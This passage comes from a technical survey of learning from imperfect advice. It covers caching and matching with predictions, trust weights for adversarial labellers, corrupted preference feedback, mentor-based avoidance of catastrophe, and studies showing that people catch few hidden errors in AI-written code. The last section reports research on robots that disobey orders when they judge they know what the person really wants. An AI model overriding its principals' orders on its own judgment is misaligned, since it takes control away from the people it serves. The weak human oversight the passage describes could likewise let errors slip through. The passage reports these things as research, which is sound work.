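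The trade-off in the table comes from the coin, not from caching itself. *Robustifying Learning-Augmented Caching Efficiently without Compromising 1-Consistency* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm with a consistency of 1 and a robustness of 2Hₖ + 2, or 12.4 for 100 pages. *Towards Optimal Robustness in Learning-Augmented Paging* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lowers the robustness to Hₖ plus a constant while keeping the consistency at 1. No algorithm without predictions can have a ratio below Hₖ, which is 5.2 here. A caching algorithm can therefore benefit fully from perfect predictions and still be almost as safe as if it had none.

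### When full trust rules out full protection

In other problems, such as online bipartite matching, no algorithm can have both. Suppose a charity has shifts to fill. Volunteers arrive one at a time, each names the shifts they could work, and the charity must assign them immediately and permanently. The ratio here is the number of assignments made divided by the largest number possible, so higher is better and 1 is perfect. Giving each volunteer any free shift they can work achieves at least 1/2. The best possible guarantee without advice is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63.

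In *Online bipartite matching with imperfect advice*, Choo, Gouleakis and colleagues (2024) prove that an algorithm with a consistency of 1 can't have a robustness above 1/2, whatever form the advice takes. The proof starts from a charity with two shifts and two volunteers. The first volunteer can work either shift, but the second can work only one, and the charity doesn't yet know which. If it follows advice on this and the advice is correct, it fills both shifts. If the advice is wrong, the first volunteer takes the only shift the second could have worked, and the other shift stays empty.

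Now suppose there are many such pairs of shifts, and all the flexible volunteers arrive first. To fill every shift when the advice is right, the charity must follow it every time. If the advice is wrong, half the shifts can no longer be filled by the time the other volunteers arrive and reveal the error. The charity's guarantee is then 0.50, compared with 0.63 if it had ignored all advice.

The conflict remains if the charity follows the advice only some of the time. If it follows the advice with probability s, it fills a share (1 + s)/2 of the shifts when the advice is right and 1 − s/2 when it is wrong. These shares always add up to 1.5. Choo and colleagues prove that no algorithm's consistency and robustness can add up to more than 1.5, so an algorithm that keeps the full robustness of 0.63 can have a consistency of at most 0.87.

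Known algorithms fall short of this limit. With τ = 0.1, Dallot and colleagues' method guarantees a robustness of 0.593 and a consistency of 0.659. Tossing one coin at the start, to decide whether to follow the advice throughout or never, gives a consistency of 0.740 at the same robustness, calculated from figures in *Learning-Augmented Online Bipartite Fractional Matching* (Choo, Jin and Shin, 2025). That paper's algorithm, which may split an assignment between several shifts, reaches about 0.786, while the limit at this robustness is 0.907. Tossing a coin for every request does have the advantage that its guarantee holds for every stretch of arrivals, whereas a single coin may commit the charity to bad advice for the whole run.

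The conflict is sharper when some shifts are worth more than others. Suppose the first volunteer could work a shift worth 1 or one worth 100, and the plan assigns the shift worth 1 because a later volunteer can work only the shift worth 100. If the charity trusts the plan fully and the later volunteer never comes, it gets 1 instead of 100. As the difference in value grows, the guarantee falls toward zero.

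A little distrust, however, buys a lot of protection. Jin and Ma (2022), in *Online Bipartite Matching with Advice*, found the exact trade-off when arrivals come in two batches and the algorithm can divide its assignments. If R is the robustness and C the consistency, the best possible pairs satisfy

√(1 − R) + √(1 − C) = 1

for R between 0 and 3/4. Full consistency leaves no robustness, but a consistency of 0.99 allows a robustness of 0.19, and 0.91 allows 0.50. For arrivals one at a time, Lindermayr and colleagues guarantee a consistency of 0.81 at a robustness of 0.50. Whether 0.81 is the best possible is unknown.

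These impossibility results depend on an adversary who chooses the order of arrivals and can hide the evidence against the advice until it is too late. If volunteers arrive in random order, the early ones are a fair sample of the rest. Choo, Gouleakis and colleagues use this in an algorithm that compares the first few arrivals with a forecast and drops the forecast if it fits badly. If the sequence is long and the forecast has few enough types of volunteer to test quickly, the algorithm has a consistency of 1 and is almost as robust as the best known method without advice.

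## Judging reliability from the advice itself

A learner that uses multiplicative weights can correct misplaced trust because it sees the loss of every recommendation. If outcomes are scarce or hidden, a learner has to judge the expert mainly from the advice itself. It must then estimate both how good the actions are and how good the expert is, and the same advice may fit several combinations.

### Learning from an expert's results

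Suppose a hospital's learner can see how many of a senior physician's patients recover, but not which drug they received. *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert* (Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues, 2025) shows how a learner can use such results. The learner starts with a list of possible worlds, each with a probability. A world specifies how often each action leads to each outcome. The learner assumes that the expert always takes the best action. It multiplies each world's probability by the probability that the best action in that world would produce the expert's results, then rescales the products to add up to 1.

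For example, let there be two worlds, equally likely at first:

| | Drug A cures | Drug B cures |
|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 90% | 30% |
| World 2 | 40% | 60% |

The physician would prescribe A in world 1 and B in world 2. Nine recoveries among ten patients are 9.6 times as likely in world 1, so its probability rises from 50% to 91%. The learner therefore has good reason to prescribe A before testing either drug. If the best drug cured 90% of patients in both worlds, the learner could not tell from the results which drug it was.

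Jarne Ornia and colleagues bound the regret of a learner that then uses Thompson sampling. In each round, this learner draws a world at random according to its current probabilities and takes the best action in that world. Its regret over T rounds is at most of order √(T·(H − I)), where H is the entropy of its initial beliefs about which action is best and I is the average amount by which the expert's results reduce that entropy. If 50 actions are equally likely to be best and the results narrow them down to five, the entropy falls from 3.9 to 1.6 and the bound falls by 36%.

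In a second version, the learner acts alongside the expert and can process only one new result per round, either its own or the expert's. It processes the one that it estimates will most reduce its uncertainty about the best action. In tests with 500 possible worlds and 50 actions, the learner ignored the expert when the expert's results revealed nothing. When the worlds differed slightly in their outcome probabilities, its regret after 2,000 rounds was 8% to 12% lower than that of learners that used only one source. When the best action in the true world always gave one particular result, its regret after 500 rounds was 99% lower than that of Thompson sampling without an expert.

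### A wrong model of the expert

These gains depend on the assumption that the expert always takes the best action. Suppose world 1 is the true one, but the physician picks the better drug only half the time. Then 60% of the patients recover, the same share as with a perfect physician in world 2. The learner becomes certain of world 2 and prescribes B, which cures 30% of patients, while A would cure 90%. It does worse than the physician, and worse than a coin toss would. With enough results, the learner makes the same mistake with any physician who picks the better drug less than about 79% of the time.

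The learner can correct the error through its own experience, but only slowly. In this example, it must treat about 1.7 patients of its own to cancel each misread result. After 1,000 of the physician's results, the learner would prescribe the wrong drug to about 1,700 patients, and about 1,000 fewer of them would recover than with drug A. If it kept learning only from the physician's results, its regret would grow linearly.

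Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested two kinds of bad expert. The "mistaken" expert sometimes gave the result of a random inferior action, which at worst left regret no better than without an expert. The adversarial expert gave results that pointed to a world whose best action is a very poor choice in the true world. This raised regret above that of a learner without advice when honest results were rare, but the learner still found the true world when honest results were common enough.

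An honest but careless expert can also do lasting harm. In another test, the best action in the true world always gave a result of 2, but the expert took it only about half the time. A learner that assumes this expert is perfect gives the true world a probability of zero after any other result from the expert, and no later evidence can raise that probability. In the experiment, this learner's regret stayed high.

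The remedy is for the learner to treat the expert's habits as unknown too, keeping joint beliefs about the world and about how often the expert takes each action. In the drug example, its beliefs would allow a 60% recovery rate to come from either world 1 with a physician who is right half the time or world 2 with a perfect one. A few dozen trials of drug B can distinguish these explanations, but no number of the physician's results can. In the experiment, the learner that modelled the expert this way came to rely on its own results and avoided the high regret.

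This method assumes that the expert's habits never change and that every result comes from a real action. An adversary who invents results would violate the second assumption, and Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested the method only with the careless expert.

### A trust number that can be negative

A learner that observes no outcomes can still compare experts with one another. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) train simulated robots from preference labels, which record which of two behaviours an expert thinks is better. Their method, TTP, fits one reward function R for all the experts and a separate trust number a for each. It treats the experts as Boltzmann-rational, with a in place of the rationality number β, but allows a to be negative. An expert with negative trust usually prefers the worse behaviour, so the learner counts each of that expert's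 labels as evidence that the other behaviour is better.

TTP adjusts the trust numbers and the reward function together, in small steps that make the observed labels more likely. Each label changes the expert's trust in proportion to

(label − predicted probability) · (R₁ − R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the fitted rewards of the two behaviours, and the label is 1 if the expert preferred behaviour 1 and 0 otherwise. Suppose behaviour 1 is better by 2 and an expert's trust is currently 0.5. The Boltzmann formula then predicts that the expert will prefer behaviour 1 with a probability of 73%. The average push on the trust number depends on what the expert really does:

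| Expert | Prefers the better behaviour | Average push | Trust settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 88% | +0.30 | 1 |
| Random | 50% | −0.46 | 0 |
| Adversarial | 12% | −1.22 | −1 |

This calculation holds the reward function fixed at the correct values, but in practice the learner is still estimating it from the same labels. TTP also rescales the trust numbers so that the largest absolute value is 1, and gives experts with trust near zero less weight when it updates the reward function.

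A consistent adversary is more useful than a random expert, because the learner can reverse the adversary's labels to get good ones. With five simulated experts and 500 labels, a walking robot scored 533 with two reliable experts, two random ones and an adversary, but 263 when a third random expert replaced the adversary. With 3,000 labels, the gap disappeared. In *Tackling Biased Evaluators in Dueling Bandits*, Tang, Zhou and Huang (2025) prove that feedback lowers regret if it either matches or opposes the truth. Their algorithm has the same order of regret when the learner doesn't know the evaluators' biases, with a bounded error.

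In the main robot experiments, all four experts were simulated and one was adversarial. On a task in which a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, TTP succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for a learner that had access to the true reward. PEBBLE, a standard method that gives all experts equal weight, hardly ever succeeded, and the best competing method succeeded about half as often as TTP. On a running task, TTP scored about 800, compared with 570 for the best competing method. TTP's advantage was smaller when the fourth expert was random instead of adversarial.

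### The mirror image

Labels alone can't determine the sign of the trust numbers, just as they can't determine β. If the learner reverses the sign of every reward and every trust number, the product of trust and reward difference stays the same, and so does the probability of every label. Suppose three physicians usually prefer treatment A and a fourth usually prefers B. Either A is better and the fourth physician usually prefers the worse treatment, or B is better and the other three do. Both explanations fit the labels equally well, but a learner that picks the wrong one will choose the worse treatment.

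More labels can't rule out this reversal. Hosseini and colleagues prove that if the experts' comparisons overlap enough, unlimited labels determine the rescaled trust numbers and the reward function, except for the reversal and a constant added to all rewards. The theorem doesn't apply to their experiments because each expert labelled different pairs, leaving only the shared reward function to connect the experts.

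TTP resolves the ambiguity by assuming that reliable experts outnumber adversarial ones. It starts with all rewards equal and the same small positive trust in everyone, so the first update of the reward function is a vote in which the majority sets the direction. After that, experts who agree with the majority gain trust and those who oppose it lose trust. Hosseini and colleagues compared this with starting from large random differences in reward, using simulated labels and 200 runs for each mixture of experts:

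| Experts | Correct direction, equal start | Correct direction, random start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

With ten experts, the equal start found the correct direction in about 99% of runs whenever reliable experts outnumbered adversarial ones. It did little better than chance when the two groups were equal in size and failed when adversaries were in the majority.

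A likely reason the random start succeeds only 18% of the time is that the trust numbers overshoot. Large random differences make the first predictions far too confident, which pushes down trust in every expert. Because trust starts at only 0.01, a single step can make it negative for all of them. The learner then reverses every expert's labels, which is right only if most experts are adversarial. Hosseini and colleagues instead say that the random start points in an arbitrary direction, which the trust numbers then reinforce. That explanation is less likely because it would give a success rate near 50%.

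The majority assumption fails when most experts share a mistake, as the battery specialists in Xu and colleagues' study did about particle size. TTP would have assigned low trust to anyone who was right. Ghasemi and Crowley found the same limit for learners without audits. Hosseini and colleagues suggest using information from outside the labels to correct this. If the fitted reward function is correct except for its sign, one comparison with a known answer is enough to fix it.

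A single trust number per expert also can't represent a physician who is reliable about one disease and wrong about another. The negative range is less useful when an expert reverses only some labels. In the simulations, an adversary who reversed half the labels at random ended with trust near zero, so the learner ignored that expert's labels instead of correcting them.

### What each corrupted label costs

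Another approach limits the total number of bad labels, whoever gives them. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) studies a learner that sees a situation, picks two actions and learns only which one an expert prefers. An adversary sees the pair and the true preference, and may flip up to C labels over T rounds. Regret counts how far both actions fall short of the best one.

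If d features describe the actions, the regret of their algorithm is of order

(d√T + dC) / κ

ignoring logarithms. Here κ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns differences in reward into preference probabilities. Di and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this order for all such curves.

A rough calculation shows where the term C/κ comes from. If one action is better by a small amount g, it wins about 0.5 + κg of the comparisons. To make the two actions look equal, the adversary has to flip only about κg labels per round, so C flips last for about C/(κg) rounds. The learner can lose on the order of g in each of these rounds, for a total on the order of C/κ.

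With five features and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 500 without corruption, ignoring κ and constants. Flipping 100 labels doubles it to 1,000, and flipping 1,000 raises it to 5,500. If the adversary always flips 1% of the labels, the second term grows linearly and reaches 50,000 after a million rounds, compared with 5,000 for the first term. The regret bound is therefore sublinear only if the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

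C counts the labels that an adversary flips on top of the expert's ordinary mistakes. The preference curve already accounts for those mistakes, because it allows the expert to err more often when two actions are close. A physician with a lasting bias that the curve doesn't describe could have the same effect as an adversary, and C would then grow linearly.

The algorithm limits the damage by giving less weight to labels for pairs it has little information about, where one false label would shift its estimates most. Unlike TTP, it works without a record of who gave each label, but it can't turn a reversed label into useful evidence.

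Setting these weights requires the value of C. If C is unknown, the designer has to choose a tolerance. The bound holds with the tolerance in place of C as long as the number of flips stays below the tolerance. Above it, the theorem guarantees nothing better than linear regret. A tolerance of √T leaves the order of regret the same as without corruption, but it covers flips in only 1% of rounds when T is 10,000 and 0.1% when T is a million. Di and colleagues cite a proof that no algorithm with nearly the best regret on clean labels can keep its regret sublinear against such an adversary once the flips exceed the order of √T.

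The outlook is better if experts improve with practice. In *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2025) assume that the distortion in round t shrinks as t^(ρ − 1), with ρ between 0 and 1. They prove that regret over T rounds is at least of order √T or T^ρ, whichever is larger. The distortion therefore doesn't raise this lower limit for ρ up to 0.5. At ρ = 0.75, the limit for 10,000 rounds rises from 100 to 1,000, and at ρ = 1, where experts don't improve, it grows linearly with T.

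### When people copy earlier ratings

Di and colleagues' adversary can leave most labels intact, but in other settings every report may be biased. In *Bandit Learning with Biased Human Feedback*, Tang and Ho (2019) study a website that recommends items and sees only its users' ratings, not how much they enjoyed the items. Users also see earlier ratings and tend to agree with them. Tang and Ho note that police reports may have a similar bias, because officers may search more people in areas where earlier reports recorded more crime.

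In the first model, a rating depends on the user's own experience and on the average rating so far. For example, if users give both equal weight and 60% of them enjoy an item, the share of positive ratings converges to 60%, but more slowly because each rating partly repeats the earlier ones. If the learner knows how users combine the two influences, and the average doesn't influence them too strongly, a version of the upper confidence bound rule has sublinear regret.

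Tang and Ho's bound on the learner's loss rises steeply with the weight users give to earlier ratings. Ignoring constants, the bound for two items that differ by 0.2 is about 46 over 10,000 rounds if that weight is at most half. At a weight of three quarters, it is about 10,600, which is more than any learner could lose in that time.

In the second model, earlier ratings also influence users more strongly when there are more of them. A user's own experience counts as much as m ratings, so after n ratings it has a weight of m/(m + n). Early ratings then have a permanent effect, and the average converges to a random value instead of the item's true quality. If m is 10 and two items please 60% and 40% of users, the worse item ends up with the higher average about 17% of the time, however many people rate both. Tang and Ho prove that no algorithm can have sublinear regret in this model, because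 even infinitely many ratings contain only finite information about quality.

The website can avoid this result by hiding the earlier ratings from some users, as long as those users then report their own experience. It learns from them which item is best and recommends that item to everyone else. According to Tang and Ho's summary, hiding the ratings from √T of T users gives regret of order √T, ignoring logarithms. But the bound in their theorem is of order T to the power 3/4. For 10,000 users, that is 1,000 instead of 100. The larger figure is more plausible, because 100 honest ratings can't reliably show which of two items is better when they differ by 0.1, and always recommending the worse one would add about 1,000 to the regret.

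Later work has changed what the learner must know about the bias. *Contextual Bandit with Herding Effects* (2024) extends the approach to recommendations that depend on features of the user and the item. *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann, 2025) studies hiring committees whose members favour people like themselves. Each new employee joins the committee, so hiring from one group makes later candidates from that group look better, and the learner never observes the candidates' true quality.

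Suppose candidates from two groups have true average values of 0.6 and 0.4, and the committee multiplies each average by that group's share of committee seats. If the weaker group holds 80% of the seats, its candidates appear to be worth 0.32 and the others 0.12. The upper confidence bound rule then hires more people from the weaker group, which strengthens the bias. Faw and colleagues prove that the rule can have linear regret.

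Their own algorithm hires equally often from every group still under consideration and drops a group only when its ratings are clearly lower. The groups' shares of the committee become nearly equal, so the committee scales down both groups' values by about the same factor. In the example, they appear to be worth 0.3 and 0.2, which is the correct order. Regret grows only as log T in long enough runs, even though the learner doesn't know the strength of the bias. The method requires the relationship between share and bias to be the same for every group. If the committee undervalued one group's candidates however many of that group's members it included, equal hiring wouldn't reveal the error.

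## Asking a mentor in order to avoid irreversible mistakes

Trial and error works only when the learner can make up for its mistakes. Faw and colleagues' learner can make up for hiring some weaker candidates while it finds out which group is better, but a surgical robot can't safely find out by trial which cuts are fatal. The main safety argument for a human in the loop is that the learner can ask someone who knows the answer instead of trying a dangerous action.

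*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) illustrates the problem with two possible worlds. In the first, action a earns a reward of 1 in every round, while action b leads to a trap, a state in which the learner earns 0 forever. In the second, the two actions are swapped. A learner that doesn't know which world it is in must try one of the actions, and in one of the worlds that first try leads to the trap, so no algorithm can have sublinear regret in both.

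Theorists usually avoid this problem by assuming that there are no traps or that the learner starts over after each episode. Others compare the learner only with the best it could still do from its current state. By that measure, a learner in a trap incurs no further regret, because every action there is equally bad. Kosoy observes that standard algorithms that achieve sublinear regret under such assumptions eventually enter every trap they encounter.

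### Survival as a product

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, and the payoff of a round as the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The learner tries to maximise the product of the payoffs, which is its probability of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds.

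In each round, the learner sees a situation and either acts or asks an expert, called the mentor. When asked, the mentor shows the learner the action its fixed policy prescribes. The learner never sees the payoffs, because in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. Regret is the mentor's probability of survival minus the learner's.

Small losses matter much more when payoffs are multiplied than when they are added. A learner with a payoff of 0.99 in every round loses only 0.01 per round compared with a perfect mentor, but its probability of surviving is 37% over 100 rounds and 0.004% over 1,000. Sublinear regret in the usual sense is not enough. If the risk per round is 1/√T, the average loss goes to zero as T grows, but the risks add up to √T and catastrophe becomes almost certain. The total regret must therefore go to zero, not just the average. For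 the same reason, a fixed limit on how bad each of the learner's own actions can be, as in MixUCB, does not protect the learner over a long run.

### Why a few questions are not enough

Plaut and colleagues first prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, and nothing else restricts the problem, the worst-case regret tends to 1. In that case the learner almost certainly does not survive, although the mentor certainly would.

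In the construction, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, a range divided into f equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other slightly dangerous, and a coin toss decides which. The danger is zero at the edges of the section and rises to L/(2f) in the middle, where L limits how fast payoffs can change between similar situations. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating this limit. The mentor's answer in one section therefore gives no information about the others.

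With g questions, the learner has no answer for at least f − g sections and has to guess. It guesses wrong in about half of them, and in those sections its average risk per round is L/(4f). If f is much larger than g, the learner guesses nearly everywhere. If f is also much smaller than T, the small risks add up to a large total of order T/f. Plaut and colleagues choose f = √(gT), which meets both conditions. With f = T, the dangers would be too small. For L = 1, even a learner that was wrong in every round would have about a 61% or greater chance of surviving.

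The following figures, calculated from the construction with L = 1, are for a learner that asks √T questions and never makes a mistake in a section where it has asked:

| Rounds | Questions | Sections | Largest risk in any round | Learner's probability of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 32% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 31,623 | 1 in 63,000 | 2% |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 2,000,000 | 0.0004% |

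In the longest run, each decision carries a risk of at most one in two million, yet the learner almost certainly causes a catastrophe. Knowing all the situations in advance wouldn't help, because the learner still wouldn't know which action is safe in each section.

### When answers carry over to new situations

The learner can do better if the mentor's policy follows a pattern. Plaut and colleagues assume that the policy belongs to a known class with a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. For example, rules of the form "operate if the tumour is larger than a given size" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule operates on the smaller of two tumours but not on the larger. In the negative construction, every section has its own independent answer, so the VC dimension is f,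 which grows without limit.

They also assume that the situations are not too concentrated, so an adversary can't keep choosing the cases that are hardest for the learner. If the class satisfies a stricter condition, a finite Littlestone dimension, the adversary may choose any situations.

The second main assumption, local generalisation, is that if the learner uses the mentor's action for one situation in another, the payoff changes by at most L times the distance between the two situations. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give the example of spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray, which usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, a good description of the situation would have to place these two spots far apart. Some assumption of this kind is necessary. If every departure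 from the mentor's policy were fatal, the learner would have to avoid every mistake, which Plaut and colleagues prove is impossible even for a class with a finite VC dimension.

Their algorithm combines multiplicative weights with a check for unfamiliar situations:

1. The learner gives a weight to each policy in the class, or to each in a finite set that approximates the class.
2. With a small probability, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer. Russo and colleagues had analysed this way of learning only from rounds with a question.
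3. Otherwise, it draws a policy by weight and looks at the action that the policy prescribes. It then searches its record for the most similar situation in which the mentor took the same action.
4. If that situation is too far away, it asks the mentor and adds the answer to the record. If not, it takes the action.

The weights make disagreements with the mentor rare, and the check limits the extra risk from each one. If the learner takes a wrong action, the mentor took the same action in a similar situation, so the extra risk is at most L times the distance the check permits. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with one feature, L = 1 and a million rounds, the bounds allow about 100 disagreements at a distance of 0.0001, so the total regret is at most 0.01.

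For situations described by n features, regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Regret therefore goes to zero, and so does the share of rounds with a question. For a million rounds, again ignoring constants and logarithms, the rates give:

| Features | Regret | Share of rounds with a question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 25% |
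| 5 | 0.28 | 53% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% |

With more features, the share of rounds with a question falls much more slowly, because the mentor's answers have to cover the whole space of situations. Halving that share takes 64 times as many rounds with one feature, but about four million times as many with five. The regret bound also contains a factor of log T, which is about 14 here. With that factor, the bound exceeds 1 for three or more features and so guarantees nothing in a run of this length.

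The learner must also measure distances perfectly, which amounts to recognising every unfamiliar situation. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper that this is still a major open problem. If the learner mistakes a new kind of situation for a familiar one, it acts without asking when it most needs help.

### Earning rewards without falling into traps

A surgical robot that refuses to operate causes no surgical accidents but is useless, so the 2025 paper adds rewards. Each action now affects which state comes next, some states may be impossible to leave, and the learner never starts over. To calculate regret, Plaut and colleagues run the mentor and the learner separately from the same starting point and compare their total rewards. If the learner enters a trap that the mentor avoids, the reward it loses in every later round counts toward its regret.

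They prove that any algorithm that avoids catastrophe well enough also does well by this measure. Suppose the total regret in the catastrophe problem, added up over rounds instead of multiplied, is at most r for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. One such payoff function measures the chance of staying out of bad states, so in any round the learner is at most about r more likely than the mentor to be in a bad state. Each round's reward is at most 1, so the learner loses at most (T + 1)·r in total. This bound is sublinear in T if r goes to zero as T grows, which is why the first result had to limit the total risk.

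For T rounds and n features, a variant of the algorithm achieves regret and a number of questions both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Over a million rounds, each is about 32,000 with one feature and 316,000 with five, ignoring constants and logarithms. The learner observes no rewards and learns only from the mentor, so it cannot tell if the mentor's policy is poor.

Kosoy's learner can surpass its adviser. Kosoy assumes that the adviser never enters a trap and has at least a small probability of taking the best action. Where every action is safe, an adviser who chooses at random would meet both conditions. The learner starts with N hypotheses, each describing both the world and the adviser's habits. It picks one by Thompson sampling and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. It takes an action itself only if the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis the learner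 still considers possible. Otherwise the action could be a trap, so the learner lets the adviser act.

Over H rounds, regret against the best policy is of order H^(3/4), and the learner hands only about H^(1/4) decisions to the mentor. For 10,000 rounds, these expressions are 1,000 and 10. But both bounds also grow as N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses, so the regret bound is informative only when H exceeds about N⁶, which is a million rounds for ten hypotheses. The numbers of states and actions must also be finite.

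Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow much more general worlds, including ones that never repeat. Their learner collects the most probable models of the world until their probabilities add up to β, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across these models. This pessimism discourages it from trying anything new, so it lets the mentor act when it estimates that the mentor might do much better, or when its own worst case is a reward of zero. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and the probability of asking goes to zero, but Cohen and Hutter give no rate for either.

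Their safety theorem covers events that nobody has thought to forbid. For every model of the world, the learner also considers a twin in which rewards are zero forever once a certain event has happened. Until it happens, the two models make the same predictions, so no evidence can rule out the twin. If β is high enough, the learner always takes the twin into account and avoids the event. The probability that it ever causes the event first is at most

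(1 − β) / (c·w)

where w is the initial probability of the true model and c is the twin's initial probability divided by w. If w is 0.001 and c is 0.01, keeping this risk below 1% requires β to be at least 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter describe the learner as an idealisation, because the calculations are intractable for all but very simple sets of models.

### What a fallible mentor passes on

Plaut and colleagues guarantee that the learner survives almost as well as the mentor, so the learner also takes on the mentor's risk. A mentor who fails once in 10,000 rounds on average has only about a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 rounds, and a learner with no regret has the same chance. For a 99% chance of surviving that long, the mentor must fail no more than about once in a million rounds.

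If the mentor fails at a constant rate, the guarantee eventually becomes meaningless. Over 100,000 rounds, the same mentor has a 0.005% chance of avoiding catastrophe, so a learner that is certain to cause one has a regret of only 0.00005. Plaut and colleagues recognise this and suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application. Their 2025 paper also compares the logarithms of the two survival probabilities, which limits their ratio instead of their difference. This comparison is still meaningful when both probabilities are small, but it doesn't make the mentor safer.

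The theorem also requires the mentor's policy to be fixed, so it covers a mentor with a lasting misconception but not one who sometimes slips. A slip is recorded as a precedent, so if the learner later proposes the same wrong action in a similar situation, the check finds a match and lets it through. The weights can still make such proposals rare, since one wrong answer changes them only slightly, but the second safeguard no longer works in those situations.

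The other two methods are just as vulnerable to a single mistake by the expert. Suppose Kosoy's adviser takes an action that usually leads to a trap, and escapes by luck. Every hypothesis in which the action is dangerous implies that the adviser would never take it, so the learner rejects all of them and may repeat the action itself. Cohen and Hutter's theorem explicitly excludes events that the mentor causes. If rewards continue after such an event, the learner rules out the twin model that predicted zero reward, and the theorem no longer gives any assurance that the learner will avoid causing the event itself.

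Asking a fallible mentor can be far better than experimenting. Suppose a learner faces 100 new choices, each between a safe action and a fatal one. If it guesses, it has practically no chance of surviving them all. If it follows a mentor who errs independently in 1% of cases, its chance is 37%. Whether asking is safe enough depends on the mentor's error rate and the number of new choices.

### How well people catch a machine's errors

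The theorems assume a mentor who acts safely when asked. In practice, supervisors often have to notice problems without being asked, which may be harder. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor who would never take a dangerous sequence of actions may still fail to recognise one.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people notice errors in programs written by an AI agent. Each of 36 participants supervised the agent on six short Python tasks. The code was correct in two tasks, had an error that the automatic checks caught in two, and had an error that the checks missed in two. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and change the program before handing it over.

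Participants corrected 28 of the 71 hidden errors with a usable result, or 39%. When they missed one, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5 79% of the time. Beginners corrected 17% of the hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they corrected the error and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

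If a machine has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each round and a supervisor prevents 39% of catastrophes, its chance of avoiding one for 10,000 rounds rises from 37% to about 55%. To raise that chance to 99%, the supervisor would have to prevent 99% of catastrophes. Ten such supervisors could do this if they worked independently, but people tend to miss the same errors. In the study, the share of hidden errors that participants corrected ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Even ten independent supervisors who each caught 8% of errors would together catch only 57%.

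A laboratory study of short programming tasks can't show how often people would prevent a real catastrophe, because they might take more care when the danger is real. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that much of the research on oversight uses artificial tasks of this kind. But evidence from real work is similar. In three X-ray experiments described in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), the human detected only 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by the AI agents that helped to analyse and steer the experiments. The agents caught many errors themselves, and the human was most useful for judging whether results made scientific sense.

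These results are evidence against relying on a person to watch a machine that doesn't ask for help. They count less against the mentor theorems, in which the learner decides when a situation needs human attention. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants readily identified errors when the checks failed. A visible failure also seemed to make them more careful, but not for long. They corrected 12 of 24 hidden errors in the very next task, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

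Even when asked directly, an expert may be far less reliable than the almost perfect mentor the theorems require. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of medical questions correctly on their own, then 82.6% with advice from a language model. These were test questions, so the error rate in ordinary practice may be much lower, and few of the errors would be catastrophic.

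The same study suggests that a learner shouldn't show the mentor its own proposal before asking. A mentor who tends to agree with the learner is least useful when the learner is wrong. The physicians resisted the model's wrong advice 92% of the time when none of its cited sources seemed to support it, but only 35% of the time when at least one did. In the theorems, the mentor's answer depends only on the situation, not on what the learner proposes.

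## A robot that decides whether to obey

Plaut and colleagues' learner asks a mentor in unfamiliar situations and then copies the answer, even if it is mistaken. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that may refuse. In every round a person orders an action, and the robot either carries out the order or does what it estimates the person really wants. "Robot" here means any autonomous system. A self-driving car, for example, should let its owner take over when it drives too fast in snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident.

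### Orders as evidence

In the model, the reward of an action is a weighted sum of its features, such as price and duration. The person knows the weights and is Boltzmann-rational. The robot knows neither the weights nor the rewards it earns, so it has to estimate the weights from the person's orders, and it takes the action with the highest estimated reward. Rounds are independent, so no action can limit what the robot can do later.

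Milli and colleagues define obedience as the probability that the robot does what the person ordered. The autonomy advantage is the expected reward of the robot's action minus that of the ordered action. It is zero whenever the robot obeys, so a robot can do better than literal obedience only by disobeying some orders.

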